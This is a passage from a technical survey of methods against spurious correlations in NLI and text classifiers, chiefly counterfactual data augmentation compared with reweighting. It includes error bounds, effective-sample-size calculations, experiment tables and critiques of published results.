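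They show the same effect in a linear model with labels of 1 and −1. The valid features fall into two sets, and the third set of features is the artefact. Let $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_s$ be the average values of these features when the label is 1 (the signs reverse when it is −1). If the valid features together are as strong as the artefact, with $\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_2\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2=1$, and the noise has unit variance, least-squares training gives these weights:

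$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no edits:}\quad & \tfrac13(\mu_1,\ \mu_2,\ \mu_s)\\
\text{edits to both valid sets:}\quad & \tfrac12(\mu_1,\ \mu_2,\ 0)\\
\text{edits to the first set only:}\quad & \tfrac{1}{1+\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2}(\mu_1,\ 0,\ 0)
\end{aligned}$$

Complete edits remove the artefact and keep all the valid features, while incomplete edits also remove any valid features they leave unchanged. An unedited feature has the same value in the original and the edited copy, but the label reverses, so the model cannot distinguish that feature from an artefact.

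Incomplete edits are worse than no edits when the edited features carry too little of the signal. Joshi and He put the threshold for $\lVert\mu_1\rVert^2$ at about 0.77, although a direct calculation from their stated assumptions gives 0.5.

To test this on real data, they sorted the crowd workers' SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on test edits of each type.

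| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

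Training on single-word replacements improved accuracy on that type of edit but lowered it on every other type. Training on insertions helped only with insertions and deletions. Scores varied by several points between runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance, but the 14-point drop on negation edits after training on insertions is too large to be chance. Training on phrase replacements was more useful, probably because they cover many kinds of change.

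Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of training examples fixed. With all the types included, edited data gave higher accuracy than ordinary data up to about 2,000 examples, and lower accuracy after that. Better pretraining also removed the advantage. On MultiNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that better-pretrained models learn more from the few counterexamples already in ordinary data.

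They also confirmed the suspicion about negation, finding that hypotheses with a negation word were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MultiNLI pairs where such a hypothesis is not a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edited data and 63.3% with the same amount of ordinary data. The edits also strengthened the word-overlap cue, although accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs was below 10% with both kinds of data.

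The two sides mostly measured different things. The edited pairs help where they supply counterexamples to a cue, as the new premises do for cues in the hypothesis. They don't help with cues that the workers left alone or reinforced, and ordinary data cover more of the language for the same money. One response is to allow larger edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, and found that in some settings these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did.

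### Does BERT lack the knowledge or a reason to use it?

Adding a few well-chosen examples can also show why a model fails. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) consider two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. BERT may not represent the syntax it needs, or it may represent the syntax but have seen too few MultiNLI examples that require it. If the second explanation is right, adding a few examples of one construction should improve BERT's performance on that construction and on others.

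Their most effective method used a MultiNLI sentence as the premise and swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and trained BERT 15 times for each set size.

Adding 1,215 sentence pairs to the training set raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS from 28% to 73%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, BERT labelled 53% correctly with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training set.

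The added pairs also improved accuracy on two constructions they did not target. Accuracy rose from 33% to 83% on relative clauses, as in "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" paired with "The banker called the tourists", and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases. Pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the benefit depended on changing the syntax in a meaningful way.

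Accuracy fell on overlap pairs that were entailed, so some of the gain came from a general shift towards "non-entailment". But this shift does not explain why BERT did so well on prepositional phrases and still got only 13% on passives. Adding passive sentences instead helped even less, with an accuracy of 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented much of the relevant syntax but may represent passives poorly. BERT can still learn to handle passives, as McCoy and colleagues showed by training it on HANS-style pairs.

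The method takes little work because a program can make the pairs from any collection of sentences, but some of the labels are wrong. For example, "the buyer met the seller" does entail "the seller met the buyer". These errors did not noticeably reduce accuracy on MultiNLI, perhaps because so few pairs were added.

### Examples from language models

Language models can now write edits much more cheaply than crowd workers can. Román Jaimes extended the premise edits described earlier to training pairs with strongly predictive phrases. GPT-5 mini wrote the edits, and both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each one. The resulting 14,631 counterfactual examples and their originals formed the contrast data. Within each pair of original and counterfactual, a phrase such as "nobody is" no longer predicts the label.

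The model was ELECTRA-Small, already trained on SNLI. Further training on the contrast data alone raised its consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original and edited pairs correctly. But its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%, and it fell further with more contrast data. Román Jaimes attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, resampled for each pass through the data, kept ordinary accuracy at 88.4% with the same consistency.

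The 81.0% is weak evidence of general robustness, because the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, with the same editor, judges and kind of phrase. The mix of labels may also have raised the score. None of the edits produced a neutral pair, so only a sixth of the contrast data are neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. A model that learned to answer "neutral" less often would do better on the contrast test, which has the same mix, and worse on ordinary pairs. That could account for some of the apparent forgetting. A test on HANS or on the crowd workers' edits would help to separate these effects.

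Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, changed the training objective as well as the data. For each example *x*, they made a copy $x^+$ that keeps the label by hiding a few words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, from parts of speech that had little effect on accuracy. GPT-4o mini wrote a counterfactual example $x^-$. An extra loss then rewards the model for representing the original as closer to the copy than to the counterfactual example, by at least a margin *m*:

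$$\max\big(0,\;d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)+m\big)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the model's internal representations. The table shows accuracy for RoBERTa-large, averaged over three runs. The "hard" sets leave out MultiNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. DISCO is an earlier method in which a language model writes counterfactual examples and a model trained for the task filters them.

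| Training | SNLI | Human-edited SNLI | MultiNLI hard, matched | MultiNLI hard, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5% | 69.9% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| With human edits | 88.3% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| With DISCO | 79.8% | 78.7% | 68.4% | 67.6% |
| SALAD | 88.4% | 80.9% | 74.1% | 74.9% |

SALAD gained 11 points on the human-edited pairs, which is better evidence than Román Jaimes's test because different editors wrote them, but it gained less than a point on MultiNLI. When Bae and colleagues added a language model's counterfactual examples without the copies or the extra loss, average accuracy on the two MultiNLI sets was 68.8%, about five points lower than with standard training. The counterfactual examples therefore lowered accuracy on their own, and the rest of the method offset the drop.

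*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model make larger changes. The method first breaks a text into short statements of subject, predicate and object, such as "their burger / feels / incredibly fresh". It then runs several classifiers and treats words that are important to most of them as essential to the label, and words that are important to only a few as spurious. The language model rewrites the statements with essential words to fit a new label, keeps those with spurious words, and turns the result back into text.

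The vote has a serious weakness when the data contain artefacts like those in SNLI. If every classifier has learned that "nobody" means contradiction, the method will classify "nobody" as essential. The triggers that Wallace and colleagues found also worked on a model they had not used in the search, so different models can clearly share such cues.

BERT's reported accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.8% on human-edited SNLI pairs and from 52.3% to 87.2% on human-edited film reviews. But the 52.3% baseline is suspiciously low, because Kaushik and colleagues had already reported 82.2% on such reviews for a BERT model trained on only 1,700 ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues also report 91.1% for BERT on MultiNLI, higher than the roughly 90% that other studies report for RoBERTa-large, a much stronger model. These results need to be replicated.

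They also trained a model on IMDB and tested it on SST-2, measuring the probability that it ranks a random favourable review above a random unfavourable one. The probability was 63.2% without added data, 83.2% with their method and 83.0% with AugGPT, which only paraphrases the text and keeps the label. At least in this test, nearly all the benefit could have come from more varied text rather than from breaking the link between cue and label.

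Most of these experiments trained fairly small classifiers. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to counterfactual data for fine-tuning large language models themselves.

### Faulty edits

An edit that fails to change the correct label adds a mislabelled example. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used three open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit texts so that a multilingual BERT would change its prediction. In English, the edits succeeded 87% to 92% of the time for topic classification, but only 43% to 51% for NLI. The most common error across languages was copying. When the researchers trained models on the edits, imperfect edits limited the gains in accuracy and robustness.

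Some of these failures may have been good edits for which BERT wrongly kept its answer. The opposite error, where a classifier changes an answer it should have kept, is more dangerous for training. Inserting "nobody" very reliably makes a classifier predict contradiction, whether or not the new sentence is one. Selecting edits that change a classifier's answer can therefore favour the artefacts that the new data should correct. This is a risk for methods such as *iFlip* (2026), which gives a language model repeated feedback on its edits. Compared with single attempts, *iFlip* nearly doubled the rate at which edits changed the prediction, but took much longer.

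Counterfactual edits are safer when they are checked against the task. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Its classifier scored 62.8% on counterfactual pairs when trained on the original data, 68.7% with edits from a simple prompt and 74.6% with checked edits. Accuracy on the ordinary test also rose slightly, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

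New examples can be correctly labelled and still contain artefacts. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypotheses written by language models can contain stronger cues than those written by crowd workers, and Jin and colleagues warn that reducing text to simple statements may create new spurious patterns. Editing can also leave traces. BERT distinguished original from edited film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, although in NLI it did little or no better than always giving the more common answer. A model that can detect editing could still use an artefact to predict labels in ordinary text and reverse those predictions in edited text.

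Edits can also be used without training on them. Matton and colleagues propose having a second model rewrite each submitted text once for each value of a known cue, then averaging the main model's predictions across the versions. In the earlier example, a cue raised the probability of label 1 from 30% to 79%. If its absence lowers the odds by the same factor of nine, the version without the cue gets 4.5%. The average is 42%, so the prediction is correctly label 0, though the probability of label 0 is lower than it should be.

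Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed weights ranks examples in the same order as an ideal model that ignores the cue, if the edits change only the cue and the model has fitted its training distribution exactly. In tests with six language models on two classification tasks, a version that chooses between equal and estimated weights often came close to fine-tuning on data in which the cue was balanced. The method leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't risk forgetting. But the user must know the cue in advance, make several predictions per text and rely on accurate edits, which are still hard to get for NLI.

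## Reweighting and adding compared directly

Reweighting can use only the counterexamples already in a dataset, whereas adding examples can supply missing ones, provided that someone knows about the cue and the new examples are correct. According to *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, a shortage of counterexamples also limits group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR, which add no new examples and struggle when the smallest groups are extremely sparse.

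### How much data reweighting leaves

Suppose a task has two equally common labels and a cue that appears in half of the examples. To break the link between label *y* and cue value *c*, each example gets the weight

$$w(y,c)=\frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y,c)}$$

Each example's weight is how common its combination of label and cue would be if the two were independent, divided by how common that combination is in the data. If the cue agrees with the label in a share *a* of the examples, those examples get a weight of 1/(2*a*) and the counterexamples get 1/(2(1 − *a*)).

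The average weight is 1, but when a few weights are very large, the weighted loss depends mostly on a few examples. The effective sample size measures this cost by dividing the number of examples *n* by the mean squared weight:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}=4a(1-a)\,n$$

| Cue agrees with label | Weight if it agrees | Weight of a counterexample | Mean squared weight | What 10,000 examples are worth |
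|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 99% | 0.505 | 50 | 25 | 400 |
| 100% | 0.5 | None to weight | Undefined | Reweighting is impossible |

The effective sample size cannot exceed four times the number of counterexamples. If 99% of 10,000 examples agree with the cue, the other 100 are counterexamples. Adding another 10,000 examples that all agree with the cue would raise the effective sample size only from 396 to 398.

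Real NLI data can be worse than this. Serrano and colleagues counted 2,368 contradictions and 13 non-contradictions among SNLI's training pairs with "nobody" in either sentence. If reweighting reduced the contradictions to a third of the total weight, these 2,381 pairs would have an effective sample size of about 29.

The effective size describes how precisely the weighted data measure a model's loss. A model can still learn vocabulary and grammar from low-weight examples, so reweighting 10,000 examples is better than training on 400.

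Adding avoids this loss if the edits are perfect. If an editor copies every example, switching the cue and leaving everything else unchanged, the combined data is balanced at any level of agreement, even 100%. The 20,000 examples are worth about 10,000 independent ones, because each copy shares its content with an original. That is 2.8 times as many as reweighting gives at 90% agreement, and 25 times as many at 99%.

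### Bounds on the error

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) compare the two remedies mathematically in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. Their main example is a classifier that predicts a patient's condition from clinical notes. Within one hospital, patients with a given condition may usually see the same caregivers, so the classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's writing style instead of the condition. It will then do badly at a hospital with different staff.

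In Feder and colleagues' causal model, the condition *Y* determines the medical content of a note, and the text *X* depends on that content and on the caregiver *C*. The link between *C* and *Y* can change from one hospital to another, while everything else stays the same. They also assume that the text always reveals the medical content. They prove that the best classifier for a population where caregivers and conditions are unrelated uses only the medical content. Its accuracy stays the same however the link changes, and no other classifier has a better worst case. Reweighting and augmentation both approximate training data from that population.

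The model fits writing style better than it fits negation in NLI. A different caregiver could describe the same patient without changing the correct diagnosis, but removing "nobody" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label.

For reweighting, they use the following bound on a classifier's error *R*(*h*) in the target population. It holds with probability at least 1 − *δ* for a classifier *h* chosen before seeing the *N* training examples:

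$$R(h)\le \hat R_w(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_\infty\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

Here $\hat R_w$ is the weighted training error, $d_2$ is the mean squared weight and $d_\infty$ is the largest weight. The bound for augmentation is

$$R(h)\le \hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}d_1\big(\hat P_c,P_c\big)+\lambda$$

where $\hat R_{\text{aug}}$ is the error on the augmented data and *K* is the number of caregivers. The distance $d_1$ compares $\hat P_c$, the notes generated in caregiver *c*'s style, with $P_c$, the notes that caregiver would really have written. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The last term, *λ*, is a further cost of imperfect edits.

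With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the extra terms for reweighting total 4.2 percentage points at 90% agreement and 13.8 at 99%. For augmentation, the sampling term is 1.7 points in both cases, but inaccurate edits also add to the bound. If a classifier could tell the augmented notes from real ones with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, the distance would be at least 0.2, which would add at least 20 points to the bound. The harm could be much smaller, because harmless traces of editing increase this distance as much as serious mistakes do.

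The formula that Feder and colleagues print for $d_2$ appears to swap the training and target distributions. At 90% agreement it gives 1.64, but the mean squared weight is 2.78. At 100% agreement it gives 2, wrongly implying that reweighting could still work with no counterexamples. The bound comes from *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010), which puts the target distribution in the numerator and proves that the result equals the mean squared weight. Correcting the formula strengthens the case for augmentation, because the penalty for reweighting is larger than the printed version implies.

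The augmentation bound also differs between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, *λ* is the difference between two error rates, which is zero when the edits are perfect. The proof in the appendix instead uses a sum of two error rates, which is zero only if the best classifier makes no errors. Perfect edits don't need the term, since they reproduce the target population exactly, but for imperfect edits the proof supports a weaker guarantee than the main text gives.

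Comparing upper bounds cannot show which method will do better. If label and cue are unrelated, every weight is 1 and reweighting is the same as standard training. Its bound still has extra terms of 2.5 points, compared with 1.7 for augmentation, but that difference comes only from the choice of inequality.

Cortes and colleagues prove a lower bound that is better evidence of a real drawback to reweighting. Under certain conditions, there is a small but fixed chance that the weighted error of at least one classifier is wrong by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/(4N)}$. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.7 points at 90% agreement and 2.5 points at 99%. The result shows that large weights make errors harder to measure, but not that the classifier chosen in training will be worse than one trained on edited data.

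They also built a simple two-dimensional task in which reweighting failed. The training points were only three-tenths as spread out as the test points, so the few outlying training points got enormous weights. Even with 5,000 training points and the correct weights, the error stayed near 50%. When the training points were three-quarters as spread out as the test points, learning succeeded fairly quickly.

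### Reviews, clinical notes and a simulation

Feder and colleagues tested their augmentation method, CATO, on short restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with a favourable rating, then trained a logistic regression on word counts to predict the rating. If half the reviews mentioned food and half were favourable, this correlation would mean that the two properties matched in 86% of reviews. Reweighting 1,000 training reviews to remove the correlation would then give an effective sample size of about 480.

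For each review, CATO finds others with similar ratings for food, service, noise and ambience that differ in whether they mention food. GPT-4 then rewrites the review in the style of those matches. "Naive" augmentation pairs reviews at random, while "conditional" augmentation matches them on ratings but doesn't require them to differ in mentioning food.

| Training | Examples added | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted correlation |
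|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted | 0 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive augmentation | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional augmentation | 926 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 2,537 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

CATO gained 11 points over standard training, and reweighting gained four. Extra text alone doesn't explain the difference, since naive augmentation lowered accuracy. But CATO added over two and a half times as many reviews as either of the other augmentation methods, and Feder and colleagues did not compare sets of equal size. It is also unclear exactly what GPT-4 changed. The paper's example prompt is for changing a review's rating, although the method is supposed to change whether the review mentions food.

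CATO was tested on clinical notes by training classifiers on records from one Boston hospital and evaluating them on notes from elsewhere. Simply having a language model rewrite a note in another caregiver's style could introduce false information. For example, if one doctor mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, the model might invent a blood pressure reading when it rewrites another doctor's note in that style. CATO reduces this risk by matching patients on medications and laboratory results.

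The version of CATO used for these notes works with vectors that represent the texts. Suppose two similar patients had the same caregiver early in their stay but different caregivers at discharge. CATO takes the difference between the vectors for the second patient's early note and discharge summary, and adds it to the vector for the first patient's early note. The result estimates what the second patient's discharge caregiver would have written about the first patient. This assumes that the change of caregiver would have had the same effect on both patients' notes.

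In predicting medical conditions, CATO improved precision by more than seven points and recall by more than eight over standard training. Reweighting and group DRO also helped, but less. When the task was to find private information left in notes, the F1 score on outside data was 66.9 with standard training, 70.0 with reweighting, 66.5 with naive augmentation and 71.9 with CATO. Reweighting therefore achieved most of CATO's gain without generating any text. Naive augmentation scored highest on notes from the original hospital, so testing only on those notes would have made it look best, even though it didn't help on outside data.

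The researchers used a simulation to test how accurate the edits need to be. Each of 600 examples had features for the real task and much stronger features for an irrelevant attribute with eight possible values. A perfect edit would shift the irrelevant features all the way to a new value, but the researchers made some edits cover only part of the distance. Even when edits covered only a fifth of the distance on average, augmentation beat reweighting when correlations were strong.

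With more training examples, augmentation with these poor edits levelled off, while reweighting kept improving and eventually overtook it. The bounds show the same pattern, because more data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct inaccurate edits. However, all the corrupted edits in this test kept the correct label. In NLI, edits often go wrong by giving an example the wrong label, so a fifth of the intended change may not be enough there.

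### Comparisons on NLI

Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, compared the remedies for two cues in MultiNLI: words such as "not" and "never", which suggest contradiction, and word overlap, which suggests entailment. They either repeated existing counterexamples, which has much the same effect as upweighting them, or added synthetic ones. They made the synthetic ones by adding a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis in ordinary training pairs, as in the negation and overlap stress tests.

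They also tried a correction that doesn't change the data. A second network receives the words but not their order, and training removes from the main model's output whatever can be expressed in terms of the second network's output. Like a product of experts, this discourages the main model from relying on simple cues, but nobody has to list the cues beforehand.

The table shows average accuracy over five runs on pairs where the cue is misleading. The natural pairs come from MultiNLI, while the other test pairs contain added phrases like those in the synthetic training data. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads words in order.

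| Model and remedy | Natural, negation | Natural, overlap | Added phrase, negation | Added phrase, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, standard training | 45.7% | 59.4% | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| LSTM, 20,000 repeated pairs | 49.0% | 64.1% | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| LSTM, 20,000 synthetic pairs | 45.9% | 58.8% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| LSTM, second network | 56.3% | 69.3% | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| BERT, standard training | 71.2% | 87.0% | 41.9% | 6.5% |
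| BERT, 20,000 repeated pairs | 70.6% | 87.2% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| BERT, 20,000 synthetic pairs | 71.2% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 83.8% |

The synthetic pairs taught both models to handle the added phrases but did not help with natural sentences. Repeating real counterexamples helped the LSTM with natural sentences, though less than the second network did. BERT gained nothing from repetition. It may already have learned what it could from those pairs, as Tu and colleagues' results would suggest, or it may have memorised the copies.

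Zhou and Bansal conclude that simple changes to the data cannot fully remove these cues. The experiment supports this for repeated pairs and fixed phrases, but it provides little evidence about more varied additions. Zhou and Bansal acknowledge that more natural and diverse synthetic data might help. Min and colleagues' subject-object swaps greatly improved BERT's accuracy on HANS.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, tested a wider range of remedies on BERT. They used bias models to correct for particular cues, and separately doubled the MultiNLI training set by adding altered copies. The table shows the median of three runs on HANS and on MultiNLI, and the mean of the medians for six challenge sets, including HANS.

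| Remedy | HANS | Six challenge sets | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.8% | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Reweighting, word overlap | 69.2% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| Product of experts, word overlap | 71.0% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| Reweighting, hypothesis-only cues | 65.7% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| Adding pairs with the sentences swapped | 63.5% | 74.8% | 83.7% |
| Adding pairs with synonyms | 62.4% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
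| Adding pairs with a paraphrased hypothesis | 66.5% | 74.7% | 83.7% |

Correcting for word overlap helped most on HANS, which tests that cue. Across all six sets, the best reweighting and the best augmentation performed almost equally, each gaining less than a point. But the added copies weren't aimed at any one cue, so this comparison doesn't show what well-targeted additions could achieve.

The quality of the new labels seems to have mattered. When people checked 50 examples from each added set, they agreed with 93% of the labels for paraphrases but only 82% for synonym substitutions. Adding the synonym substitutions lowered the average score.

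Correcting for several cues at once was difficult. When Liu and colleagues multiplied together the weights for word overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length, accuracy on HANS fell to 54.6%. Weighting for sentence length alone had reduced it to 56.9%. Training a separate model for each cue and combining their predictions gave 72.5% on HANS and an average of 76.0% on the six sets. Liu and colleagues did not test a combination of three ordinary BERT models, so some of that gain may come from using three models.

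Adding other datasets helped more broadly. RoBERTa-base scored 72.0% on HANS when trained on MultiNLI and 77.0% when trained on four NLI datasets with 1.35 million pairs in total. Including Adversarial NLI, the smallest of the four, raised the average over all the challenge sets from 79.3% to 80.7%.

In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) chose their added data to counter known cues. They trained GPT-2 on SNLI to write new pairs and used an NLI model to remove pairs whose labels looked doubtful. They then rejected any new pair with a feature already strongly linked to its label, as measured by the *z* statistic from *Competency Problems*. The features included words, sentence length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

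GPT-2 had learned the artefacts so well that the program would have rejected about 85% of its pairs. The researchers therefore trained it further to avoid the features that caused rejections. The table compares BERT's results with those an earlier paper reported for a product of experts. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong.

| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
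| Standard | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original data plus filtered new pairs | 90.7% | 81.8% |
| Filtered original data plus filtered new pairs | 88.1% | 82.8% |
| Product of experts on the original data | 90.1% | 82.2% |

Adding new pairs while keeping all the originals raised accuracy on the hard pairs without lowering ordinary accuracy. Filtering the originals as well raised accuracy on the hard pairs by another point but lowered it on the full test set by more than two. The product of experts scored between these two methods on SNLI-hard, and it avoided the roughly 60 hours on a powerful graphics processor needed to train a generator and produce the new pairs.

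### Combining the two

Adding counterexamples and reweighting can reinforce each other. If an artefact agrees with the label in 99% of 10,000 examples, reweighting reduces the effective sample size to about 400. Adding 900 correctly labelled counterexamples to the original 100 raises the effective sample size after reweighting to about 3,600.

Reweighting also gives more weight to errors in the new examples. If 180 of the 900 additions have the wrong label, they make up only 1.7% of the dataset. But because counterexamples receive half of the total weight, these 180 errors would account for 9% of it.

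Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss*, weight added examples by difficulty instead of by cue. Among the copies of one training example, a copy *z* gets the weight

$$\alpha_z=\frac{\exp(\ell_z/\lambda_P)}{\sum_{z'}\exp(\ell_{z'}/\lambda_P)}$$

where $\ell_z$ is the model's loss on that copy and $\lambda_P$ controls how uneven the weights are. If $\lambda_P$ is 1 and five copies have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, the hardest copy gets 63% of the weight. The weights for each original still add up to one, so the method can't correct an imbalance between originals unless some of the copies are counterexamples.

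BERT made the copies by replacing 40% of the words in each sentence. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the average test score was 79.6 without the copies, 79.7 with equally weighted copies and 80.5 with the new weights. These tests don't target artefacts, so they show only a small general benefit.

The choice of labels made a much larger difference. Replacing a word can change the correct answer, so Yi and colleagues had another trained model label the copies. When they kept the original labels instead, the average score on development data fell from 84.5 to 78.1, below the 83.5 achieved without copies. Some of this drop would probably occur with equal weights too, but a copy with the wrong label tends to have a high loss, and this method gives it more weight.

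Weights can also help decide which examples to alter. For image classifiers, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) warns that training can become unstable when a few examples get very large weights. Its method therefore uses the weights to choose which images to augment. Images that follow the unwanted pattern are most likely to be blended with a picture of the unwanted concept, which weakens the pattern without changing the label.

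Studies disagree on whether correcting both the data and the training method gives an additional gain. Zhou and Bansal found none when they combined their changes to the data with the second network. Wu and colleagues found one when they used a product of experts with their generated data, and reported better results than any earlier method on the hard sets of both SNLI and MultiNLI. They ran the combined experiments only once, but their generated data was much more varied than repeated pairs or fixed phrases, which may explain the difference.

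In work on images, *SAGE* (2026) found that adding generic synthetic pictures had little effect on worst-group accuracy or reduced it, whereas a training set with pictures of underrepresented groups raised it by 4.3 to 6.1 points. The study also used synthetic pictures to retrain a network's last layer, as in DFR. On Waterbirds, a dataset where the background usually matches the type of bird, retraining on real balanced data still gave the best worst-group accuracy, 89.7%.

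### When to use each remedy

Reweighting is the safer choice when every group has a good number of real examples, because it cannot introduce new mistakes. Groups are often large enough when the cue is the source of a text. For instance, one hospital may have deliberately collected notes that mention drug abuse, so a model can learn to associate that hospital's style with drug abuse. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 training methods on such problems and found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remains a strong baseline. The comparison included group DRO, Just Train Twice and DFR, but its only two augmentation methods blend existing examples, so it did not test rewritten texts like CATO's.

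Adding examples becomes more attractive than reweighting as counterexamples get rarer, and it is the only option of the two when there are none. A language model can change a cue such as writing style or an irrelevant mention of food without changing the label. For negation in NLI, it is usually safer to write a new premise for the same hypothesis, or an entirely new pair, and then have someone check the label.

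The better choice also depends on the size of the dataset. With a few hundred examples, even rough edits may be better than a handful of heavily weighted counterexamples. A dataset of hundreds of thousands with the same level of agreement between artefact and label contains many more real counterexamples, but the edits are no more accurate.

Group weights and targeted edits both require knowing what the cues are. When the cues are unknown, the alternatives are to use a weak model to find the easy examples, as Zhou and Bansal's second network does indirectly, or to add data from writers given different instructions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding other datasets improved results on most of the challenge sets without anyone specifying a cue, but it required far more data than the other remedies.

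## Evidence from large language models

BERT and RoBERTa learned NLI from one labelled dataset, so researchers could count the cues in that dataset and then check whether the models' answers followed them. A large language model is first trained to predict text from much of the web. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and users often use it for tasks they have no training examples for. So no single set of labels explains its behaviour, and outsiders usually can't see the training data.

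Artefacts can enter at each stage of training. Web text may link a disease with one sex, instruction data may use the same phrasing for every question on a subject, and the preferred answers in preference data may tend to be longer. Solved examples in a prompt can also introduce cues, and Elazar and colleagues found evidence of this in tests of GPT-3.

### Sentence structure as a cue

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested whether models learn to associate a subject area with a sentence structure. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of facts and wrote the sentences for each type of fact in their own sequence of parts of speech. To keep the wording from revealing the subject, they stated only that the two things were related, as in "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France".

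They fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model, on 21,606 such examples. They then tested whether the models could complete the pairs in sentences with the structure they had seen for that type of fact, or with the structure of another type. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three instruction-tuned models. The examples illustrate each change with a simpler question.

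| Change to the prompt | Example | Usual structure | Another type's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53–84% | 44–63% |

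Changing the structure lowered scores by 41 to 54 points even when the wording was otherwise intact, with the largest drop in the largest model. Substituting antonyms, which changes the meaning, made almost no difference.

The experiment shows that models can learn this link, but two details weaken the claim that structure overrides meaning. First, a sentence saying that Paris has "a fundamental association" with something doesn't specify a country, so the structure was often the only guide to the intended answer. Second, accuracy collapsed when random words were substituted in the same sequence of parts of speech, so the models must have relied partly on particular words.

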